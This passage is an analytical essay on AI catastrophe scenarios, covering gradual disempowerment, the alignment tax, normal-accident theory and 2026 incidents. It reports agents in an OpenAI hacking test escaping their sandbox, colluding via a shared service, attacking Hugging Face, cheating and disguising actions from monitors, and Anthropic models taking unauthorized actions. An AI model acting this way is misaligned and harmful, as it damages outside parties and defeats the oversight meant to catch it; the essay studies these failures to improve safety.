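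Carl Shulman, who helped develop the precipice model, thought governments would step in. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. Countries this large regulate companies and invade small states for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were at least honest, a handful of leaders would learn that they were about to die and could force a slowdown. Shulman compared this to nuclear war, which each leader has a personal reason to avoid. He didn't rule out that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

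Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance that competition between two or more cultures would drive them extinct this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. Three years later his estimates for similar scenarios were several times higher, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

Another participant offered a more plausible version of the Flash War. Leaders might see that their AI excels in other fields and wrongly assume that it is equally good at military bargaining. The AI, sincerely trying to help, might then recommend an automatic threat that it wrongly thinks is safe. Shulman thought that an AI capable enough to be given such authority would probably forecast the danger well. This seems less certain under time pressure, because a state that fears its rival may hand over authority before testing the system properly.

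### How much depends on the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to align a system. If the tax is nearly zero, competition gives companies no reason to skip alignment, and the Production Web must have some other cause. If it is large, careful companies keep losing to careless ones unless a law or an agreement protects them.

Christiano thinks the lasting cost of looking after people is tiny. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income while everyone else saves 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate. This person's wealth then grows 10,000^(0.95/0.99) times, or about 6,900-fold, and their share falls by about a third.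 In an economy that rich, keeping everyone alive and comfortable would take a very small fraction of income.

A larger tax would change the result. A company that grew half as fast as the economy would grow only 100-fold in the same period and keep 1 percent of its original share. The savings example may also be the wrong model for a market with nearly identical products, where customers can switch to a slightly cheaper supplier and a small difference in cost might ruin a company within a few years. Christiano thinks a war between rivals, or the seizure of their property, would shift wealth much faster than differences in saving.

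Critch is more concerned about the early years, when owners still need to check on their systems. Suppose that an automated company could close a deal in an hour, but that the board takes another day whenever it reviews one. If the board reviews one deal in ten, the average deal takes 3.4 hours, and the company works less than a third as fast as a rival with no reviews. If it reviews one in a thousand, the company is only about 2 percent slower. (This assumes that the company handles one deal at a time, and a firm that handled many at once would lose less.)

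The number of reviews a company needs depends on how much its owners can trust the AI. Better alignment research therefore reduces the competitive pressure as well as the technical danger, which supports Christiano's priorities. But the board needs a way to know that fewer reviews are safe, and a competitor may stop reviewing before it knows this. Shulman's argument suggests another way to escape this pressure, because the largest countries could accept a high alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller ones. The size of the tax then matters less than whether a few governments can agree to accept it together.

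Christiano noticed a tension in Critch's position. Critch had argued that companies will solve much of the alignment problem themselves, because nobody wants to deploy an unreliable product. But in Critch's story, companies choose less aligned systems because they are faster. Critch replied that companies stop improving reliability once a system is reliable enough to give their own side an advantage, and that level may be well short of what the world as a whole needs.

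### Either failure may be necessary

Rohin Shah, who summarized both stories in his newsletter, pointed out that Critch's Production Web emphasizes failed coordination and Christiano's 2021 story emphasizes failed alignment, but each story relies on both failures. He wrote that neither story would seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

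Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires both alignment and coordination to fail, and that these failures are independent, with probabilities of 40 and 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent, and halving either probability reduces it to 10 percent. Which problem to work on would depend on which is easier to improve and how many people are already working on each. Real failures are probably not independent, since a race leaves less time for alignment research.

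The practical dispute was therefore fairly narrow. Critch wanted more new researchers to study cooperation among AI systems and the institutions that use them, but he didn't want Christiano to change jobs. Shah thought an additional technical researcher would probably do slightly more good working on alignment, but that personal interest mattered more than this difference.

Shah's point applies less well to the stories at the two ends of the table. The Flash War can happen without any alignment failure. The sudden takeover requires hardly any coordination failure beyond one laboratory's decision to build the system, which is why people who expect a sudden takeover see little use in better bargaining between companies.

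## Could humans lose control of society even if every AI obeyed its user?

Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether a company's AI would stay loyal to the company's owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., released in January 2025 and published later that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference) asks the more basic question of why companies, governments and cultures serve people at all. It argues that they do so because they have always needed people to work, think and consent. If AI removes that need, the paper argues, people could permanently lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system plots to seize power.

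New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and his co-authors think this was only because people remained necessary. They also think humans could go extinct if they lose influence, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that competition might direct elsewhere.

### What people supply now

A bakery pays its baker because it needs her labor, and other firms make shoes because she has wages to spend. If a machine bakes more cheaply, she loses both her wage and her small influence on what other firms produce. As in Critch's Production Web scenario, competition makes it costly to keep her, and later to keep human managers and investors.

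The people who created and spread cultural ideas also had to farm, trade and raise children while believing them, so an idea that ruined its believers usually died out. AI systems that write songs, argue about politics and keep people company can spread an idea whether or not anyone could live by it. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who disputes much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls this a great point.

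Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so citizens have something to bargain with. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or other natural resources. A government with oil wells can pay its police without taxing wages, so it has less reason to give its citizens a say.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI could replace them. However, political scientists disagree about how much damage oil does, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from, although Norway still taxes wages and relies on its citizens to run the state.

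### How the losses add up

Normally people use one kind of influence to protect another. For example, voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes the machines. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this protection fails when all three kinds weaken together. Automated companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favor of more automation, which increases their profits further. AI may also give governments more power over what people believe, which makes it harder to organize against the change.

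The total loss of influence depends heavily on the strength of these links. Suppose automation directly removes 10 percent of people's influence in each area, and each loss in one area causes a further loss *f* times as large in each of the other two. The total loss *x* in each area is then 10 + 2*fx*, so *x* = 10/(1 − 2*f*). If *f* is 0.1, people lose 12.5 percent of their influence. If *f* is 0.4 they lose half, and at 0.45 they lose all of it. If people instead respond to a loss in one area by strengthening their position in the others, *f* is negative, and at −0.25 they lose less than 7 percent.

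Davidson raised this last possibility in discussion with the paper's authors. He asked why the three areas, which serve people fairly well today, wouldn't help keep one another healthy. The paper's answer is that competition pushes in the same direction in all three. That explains where the first 10 percent comes from, but nobody has measured *f*.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz argues the point much more confidently than the paper does. He treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome unless something worse happens first, even if AI is aligned with its users and developers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers could bargain very effectively.

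### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's main economic objection is that the income of a fully automated economy has to go to somebody. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. If they earn wages, competition from further copies should leave them little beyond their running costs, and governments could tax away more than half of any surplus. So he expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people but remain under human control.

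Kulveit replied that income from property is less secure than it looks, because it is hard to pick investments while technology is transforming the economy, and because property is worth something only as long as the state protects it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since people's savings already depend on the state. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that workers who lose their savings can still earn, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

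That participant also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is less true now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Another reader noted that even when it was true, the legal barriers restricted AI systems at least as much as people, so they explained why a few investors would get richer but not why AI systems would.

I think Davidson is right about where the income would go at first. But insecure property is a serious problem for anyone without influence over the state, which would be nearly everyone.

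Davidson accepts this. He finds the paper's mechanism much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose power while a few owners and officials keep it. Those few would only have to let the market run, without staging a coup.

This narrows the disagreement, since permanent rule by a few hundred people would also be an existential catastrophe. Davidson's objection is therefore more about who ends up in charge than about how bad the outcome is for everyone else. He guesses that literally everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

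### Who decides what people want?

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money still choose what to consume. Those who fall for addictive or harmful material will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but still influence US political debate. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners often want whatever earns the most, and many people already publish clickbait they don't believe in.

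Another reader offered a better reason for hope. People who want humans to stay in charge might fund only 1 percent of AI-made content. If that is enough to produce material about as engaging as the other side's, the other side's extra content adds little, and readers can choose the message they prefer. This could be true of entertainment, since people have limited time to watch it. It is less clear for beliefs, since people also judge what is normal by how often they hear it.

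### Would truthful advisers prevent it?

Greenblatt made the most direct challenge to the paper. David Duvenaud, one of its authors, called it an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Greenblatt supposes that people with money or power each have a very capable AI that really tries to serve them. A company director could ask this AI what would happen if the board handed over the company. If the AI predicted that the directors would lose control for good, they would vote against it. Greenblatt thinks this requires no coordination, only that each person wants to keep what they have.

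Such people would not need to fall behind either, because their AI systems could invest and compete as hard as anyone else's and let their owners decide what to do with the proceeds. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of the world's output today. Another reader replied that living as comfortably as people do now would take nearly all of today's output. That is a fair correction, but if the economy grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would also cost about 1 percent of output.

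A defender of the paper answered with an example of two competing teams. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, with no human in control of it. Greenblatt replied that B should ask its AI to make B's *people* as powerful as possible, because the AI could then do everything A's AI does, and keeping people in charge would put B at almost no disadvantage.

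Greenblatt agrees that the result is very different if alignment is unsolved. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety work that has an even chance of success. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one third. Its chance of winning with an AI it can trust falls from a half to a sixth. Greenblatt attributes this drop to the difficulty of alignment, which he expects developers to have to overcome only once.

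The defender doubted that the problem would ever be over. A perfectly obedient AI might tell its user that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and the user can say yes. After ten such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A misaligned successor would do the final damage, but obedient AIs would have built it at their users' request, without giving anyone bad advice.

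People may also knowingly trade away their long-term control. One of the paper's authors imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI takes over and does what it wants. Each ruler who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, because they have to stay competitive now to have any influence later. Davidson asked why the ruler wouldn't choose an AI that would keep representing his interests. The author answered that the ruler may not have that option without a sacrifice. This is possible, but the paper doesn't show that the sacrifice would be large, and Greenblatt thinks it would be small.

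Warnings also help only people who want them. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that follows people's preferences can't make them wiser than they want to be. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them, but he didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes also doubted that better advice would have stopped American officials from restricting COVID tests early in the pandemic. They were probably asking what the standard procedure was, or which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and an obedient AI would have answered those questions.

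Duvenaud says he isn't certain the paper is right about advisers. He thinks it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also compete to make threats they can't take back, or fear that a complicated deal to share power would eventually leave their own side with none.

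### Whose AI is it?

Greenblatt assumes that AI systems inside organizations will serve particular people. Kulveit doubts this because leaders mostly serve the organizations they run. A chief executive who ignores growth or a minister who ignores the needs of the state soon loses the job. An AI working for a ministry would likewise serve the ministry, whatever the minister privately wanted.

Kulveit described what a warning from such a system might sound like. The system politely agrees that people are losing control and says that avoiding this would take a massive reform of the government. It then explains that it can't help destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers would notice, and offers mental health advice instead.

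Kulveit points out that making the government's AI obey the president personally would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and that both officials and citizens would resist it. But the arrangement that protects people from a dictator also leaves no particular person in control of the AI. Davidson asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Duvenaud expects that purpose to be muddled. In his example, some officials want the government's AI to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first. Factions keep editing its instructions until it mainly serves the growth of one part of the government.

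This is the paper's best reply to the adviser argument. It doesn't depend on a disloyal AI or on foolish leaders. Its weakness is that elected governments already work this way, with civil servants who serve the law and not the minister's private wishes, yet voters can still change the law. Kulveit must also argue that voters lose that ability once the state no longer depends on them.

### What happened to the kings

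Both sides use the history of monarchy to test these ideas. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from a thirteenth-century customs service. Kulveit notes that medieval kings had a large say in what it collected and could spend the money. Today its officials still act in the king's name, but he has no real power over them, which shows that formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries.

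One reader objected that the decline of royal power was neither gradual nor peaceful. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers quietly because they had seen what could happen. If AI followed this pattern, it would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is close to the older story of an AI takeover.

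The objection is a good one, and the example has a second problem, which is that the people who overthrew Charles I were not obeying him. A king whose every soldier and tax collector did exactly as he wished would have been very hard to remove, so his fall can't show what happens when all the servants are loyal. The example does show that loyalty can shift from a person to an office. Over time, officials came to owe their loyalty to the Crown as an institution, and nobody now thinks them disobedient for ignoring the king's private opinions on tax.

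The English aristocracy is a better example for the paper. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud says that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. They still had little part in the enormous new source of wealth that the Industrial Revolution created, and this didn't require their stewards to betray them.

But an aristocrat with an excellent investment adviser, the kind Greenblatt has in mind, could have moved his money from land into factories and railways. The new wealth also went to other people. Many groups have lost power to other groups without treachery, but people have never lost it to something that isn't human.

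Duvenaud tries to fill that gap by imagining monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, while other people care only about growth. The representatives see what is coming, but they earn less than people who don't represent monkeys, and they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and governments bid up the price of the land until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they are ruined by the cost of rent. Greenblatt would dispute that the representatives earn less, since an aligned AI should be able to earn as much as any other, and if he is right, the monkeys would keep the forest.

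### Alignment at one level and not the next

Großmann reaches a conclusion close to Kulveit's by a different route. His claim that good parts do not guarantee a good whole applies both to systems within a group and to groups within a society. A company that has aligned its agents as a team faces the same problem when the team deals with customers, regulators and rivals.

He cites several studies of the first step. De Marzo and colleagues gave simulated agents default opinions and found that the pressure to conform could push a whole population toward the opposite view. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents spoke could substantially change the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions. Nakamura and colleagues found that letting agents with a shared goal talk privately could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and make the group perform worse.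 Sometimes, though, agents discussed colluding and then didn't do it.

For the second step, Großmann uses the example of predictive policing, where software sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The software does what its designers asked, but the city's records give a distorted picture of where crime happens.

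These studies are useful but modest. They show that groups can behave in ways none of their members wanted, which ordinary committees already do. None of the studies shows people permanently losing control. Researchers identified the policing loop, and a police chief who understood it could correct for it.

Another part of Großmann's paper poses a bigger problem for the adviser argument. He points out that an AI can change the preferences by which people later judge it, and calls this performative target shift. Suppose a man consults his AI every day for ten years and gradually comes to think it is sensible to let machines run things. His AI then helps him hand over control, as he now wants. It has served him perfectly by his present standards, but not by those he held ten years earlier. Checking whether the AI obeys could not settle whether it served him well. Davidson would add that the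 man may have learned something, because leaving decisions to a wiser and well-meaning system could be a good choice.

Kulveit's position also depends on what "aligned" means. He says that AI which does what its developer wants, and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, would not prevent gradual disempowerment. He agrees that AI would prevent it if it did what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking longer. Nobody knows how to build that kind of AI, and companies mostly aren't trying to.

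### When alignment is only partly solved

Davidson also made the best case he could for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop AI, and hundreds of others sell customized versions of it. The systems don't seek power, but they pursue their own pointless projects a little when they can get away with it. Customers like products that flatter them and that don't dwell on the long-term risks. People who hand over the most control to AI get ahead of their neighbors and adopt beliefs that justify their choice. Those who object start fewer AI companies and gradually lose influence.

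This story depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for a long time, and Davidson doubts that it would. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would spend those years working on alignment. If they were nearly aligned, they should make progress and become more so. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. He allows one exception, a world in which people could make AI truthful and loyal to them but choose not to. That world fits the coordination-centered view very well, since the technical solution exists but nobody has enough reason to use it.

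### What could be measured

Most of this dispute consists of thought experiments, but researchers could test several of its premises before AI replaces most workers.

| Premise | What to measure | What would support the paper |
|---|---|---|
| People have political influence because states need their work | Civil liberties and public services in countries where governments come to rely less on taxing wages | They get worse, even in established democracies |
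| An institution's AI will serve the institution | Who can change the instructions of AI systems in ministries and companies, and how often staff overrule them | Fewer people can, and staff stop noticing errors |
| Whoever produces most of the culture shapes what people want | Beliefs of people who see different amounts of equally engaging material on each side | Beliefs follow the amount |
| Better advisers don't make agreement easier | How often negotiators reach a deal as the AI on every side improves | Deals become no more common, or rarer |
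| People won't heed warnings | Whether users pick a frank adviser over a flattering one, and act on what it tells them | Most prefer flattery |

Davidson already expects wages to fall as a share of income, so a fall would not show that people were losing control unless their political influence fell too. If officials stopped overruling an AI, that would not show a loss of control either, because the AI might have become better than they were. Researchers could check by planting mistakes in its advice and counting how many the officials catch.

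The negotiation experiment would test Duvenaud's question directly, and researchers could start it with existing models. They would need to improve every side's adviser at once, because improving only one would mostly show how well it exploits the others. They would also need to include deals in which some people could gain by leaving others out, since AI diplomats that always agreed might be doing so at the expense of people excluded from the negotiations.

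Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them when it arrives. This is reasonable if the early losses of human influence are reversible. But if Kulveit is right about how these losses reinforce one another, people would be best able to act in the early years, when measurements of human influence had hardly changed.

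## How can accidents happen when alignment methods work?

A company with a reliable method for aligning its AI systems could still cause a disaster if its staff skipped the method, used it on the wrong model or broke it while tidying up code. This danger is simpler than the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, because it could arise without an economic transformation or even a competitor.

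Sociologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent such accidents. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that it often can't, while researchers who studied high-reliability organizations argue that it can.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers never planned and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. Perrow expected accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants.

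His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which went roughly like this:

1. Workers were clearing a blocked filter when the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A yellow maintenance tag hid an indicator light, and eight minutes passed before an operator noticed.
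3. The reactor heated up, the rising pressure opened a relief valve, and the reactor shut itself down as designed.
4. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel went off, so the operators thought the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
5. Backup pumps forced in more water. A gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, and the operators, who had learned to avoid overfilling it, cut the flow.
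6. More than two hours passed before somebody shut a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the yellow tag to show how a trivial detail can mislead operators. The stuck valve and its misleading light mattered more than the tag. The official investigators concluded that the eight minutes without emergency water mainly added to the confusion.

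The staff could have coped with any one of these faults. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often. He also doubted that more safety devices would help much, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

### Organizations that rarely fail

The Berkeley researchers LaPorte, Rochlin and Roberts studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and aircraft carriers. A carrier lands jets on a short, moving deck with a young crew that changes constantly, yet disasters are rare. Perrow had argued that complexity calls for local judgment while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and that an organization can't have both. The carriers managed both by switching between them. Orders came down through the ranks in quiet periods, but during landings the person who saw a problem could act on it,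 and even a junior sailor could stop a plane from landing.

These high-reliability organizations also look for problems by studying near misses and encouraging people to report their own mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend the same habits to AI developers, though they warn that these habits alone will not be enough for AI.

A clean safety record can't settle the argument between Perrow and the Berkeley group. A plant with a 1 in 500 chance of a meltdown each year has a 92 percent chance of running for 40 years without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore examined close calls instead. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear war, and found so many near misses that he ended up closer to Perrow's view.

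Most cases depend on whether people get small, survivable warnings and act on them, and whether they have time to stop. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and the operators also cut the flow of water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the plant at Three Mile Island never received them. Perrow could call the meltdown there inevitable, while someone from the Berkeley group could answer that sending those instructions would have prevented it.

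AI developers have a large advantage over reactor operators because they can safely stop a training run at any moment, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. By Perrow's standard, that makes an AI laboratory loosely coupled. In other ways, AI developers are worse placed than people who run reactors or aircraft carriers. Physicists understand how a reactor works, but nobody fully understands what a trained model has learned. Carrier crews have also had decades to refine their routines, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Coupling can also tighten over time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch notes that people often patch a tightly coupled system by coupling it even more tightly.

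### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Human labelers chose the happiest of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers rewarded the language model for continuations that the second model scored highly. They also penalized it for drifting too far from natural language.

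*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how someone reorganizing the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever the labelers liked least. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model, and the model went on writing natural language. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

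The training method worked well throughout. It found the thing that people had marked as worst and produced it reliably, and a weaker method would have done less damage. Two errors also combined to give a result that neither would have produced alone, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But the system was loosely coupled, so the bad text stayed in the laboratory and the researchers could simply fix the code. (Hendrycks and his co-authors say the text was also hate-filled, which the original paper does not report.)

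The researchers proposed a remedy from the high-reliability school. Any worker in a Toyota factory can pull an Andon cord to stop the production line. A similar device would have let any labeler stop the training run while the researchers slept.

A good method can fail because of a deadline, even if it has no bugs. Hendrycks and his co-authors tell a story in which a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards won't be adequate for the next model. The other executives reply that competitors do less, that research on better safeguards is under way and that last time turned out fine. The officer signs off and later resigns, but doesn't speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement.

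Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and a 1979 anthrax leak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to show that organizations can fail badly without competitive pressure. The examples don't fully exclude such pressure, since the anthrax came from a military laboratory during the Cold War, and they blame the loss of Challenger partly on a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. Still, none of the three involved a commercial rival about to release a product first. Hendrycks and his co-authors also rank competition above carelessness as a danger, because they think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

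### What OpenAI had set up wrongly

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a developer can have a useful safeguard and not apply it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to message one another, reached the internet and attacked real companies. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

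OpenAI acknowledged several earlier mistakes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in its technical report. Many agents shared one password to an internal service for installing software, and they came to use that service as a message board. Some of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. METR found that the test's developers had included impossible tasks by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw in a program can be exploited.

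OpenAI had also switched off the protections it uses in its public products. This was partly sensible, since a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. But the company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behavior. It used them on many training runs but not on this test, even though a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have spoiled the results.

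Warnings reached OpenAI well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents pass messages and reach the internet during training | A team notices, but the leaders who handle the July outage don't grasp what it means |
| June 27 | A security tool flags odd activity, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the run |
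| July 4 to 7 | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service | Staff take it offline, close known gaps and resume testing |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| July 19 to 21 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI traces the activity, tells Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

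OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to detect it, and then only two to disclose it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the public had known about the attack for five days before OpenAI came forward. The two weeks between the June alert and the attack are harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This closely resembles what happened with the Davis-Besse memo, except that at OpenAI the people with the information and the people who needed it worked for the same company.

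According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible but probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the investigation. METR, which worked with Redwood Research, did not check OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. If agents get better at this, monitors that rely on transcripts will become less useful.

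OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the on-call staff needed a reason to stop. It is the most useful of the changes, and is roughly the Andon cord that OpenAI's researchers had suggested seven years earlier.

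### Why these are mixed cases

The break-in involved bad behavior by the agents as well as organizational failure. OpenAI says that the agents cheated, refused to give up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Some recognized that they were attacking an outside company and continued, while others saw the same messages and declined to join in. The missing monitors would not have mattered if all of the agents had declined.

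OpenAI tested how much its ordinary protections would have helped and found that the setup and instructions from its public chatbot could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That supports the idea that a known method existed and OpenAI hadn't applied it. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents can talk to one another. If it had carried over directly to the July attack, about seven of the 700 agents would still have taken part, and one successful agent could have shown the others how.

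The organization also helped create the bad conduct. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts at complex cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. A technical pessimist can reasonably say that this was an alignment failure. Someone who holds the coordination-centered view can say that careful staff would have seen the cheating and stopped the run. Both are right about this case, just as Shah thought both kinds of failure were necessary in Critch's and Christiano's stories.

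Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a mistake in another company's testing environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first reported the cases on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the faulty tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone undisclosed for about three months.

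A misconfigured test environment can explain how those models got out, but not what the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, internet access, and the model still took a series of actions that nobody had authorized. Anthropic had again turned off the hacking safeguards, so the case doesn't show how the public version would behave. It still suggests that configuring test environments correctly would fix only part of the problem.

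Anthropic halted outside hacking tests for several weeks and announced tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and changes to the models. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The new rules for testers matter because the fault lay between two companies, each of which could assume the other had checked.

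METR wants the whole industry to learn from such events. It has counted 44 cases in which AI agents built by leading companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or falsified their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It asks companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Airlines have shared reports of near misses in a similar way for decades. We can learn little from METR's count about how dangerous AI agents are, because nobody has published how many runs went well.

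### Small risks, repeated

A small chance of error in each release becomes a large chance overall when there are many releases. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year for five years, for a total of 150 releases. If each release has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 percent. If the chance per release is 2 percent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent would require a chance per release of less than about 1 in 15,000.

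Releases may be the wrong thing to count. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July, and laboratories carry out far more training runs and tests than releases.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't. Developers copy one another's methods and use the same software, so one flaw can affect many models at once. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.1 percent error rate, or careless, with a 2 percent rate. The average rate is 1.05 percent, and 150 independent releases at that rate would give a 79 percent chance of at least one error. The true chance is 14 percent if the industry is careful and 95 percent if it is careless, which averages to about 55 percent. Shared causes therefore make it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but any error that does occur is likely to be repeated. In the extreme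 case, all 150 models have the same fault and no sound model is left to help with the damage.

Layered defenses are also weaker when one cause can disable several layers. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. Four safeguards that each miss 10 percent of problems would together miss 0.01 percent if their failures were independent. But if a single decision switches off all four in 5 percent of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 5 percent. Something like this happened in July, when OpenAI ran its test without several layers of protection.

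Learning from mistakes could lower the risk over successive releases, for example if every serious error led to a fix that halved the rate of later ones. High-reliability researchers hope for this, but it works only if the first errors are small enough to survive.

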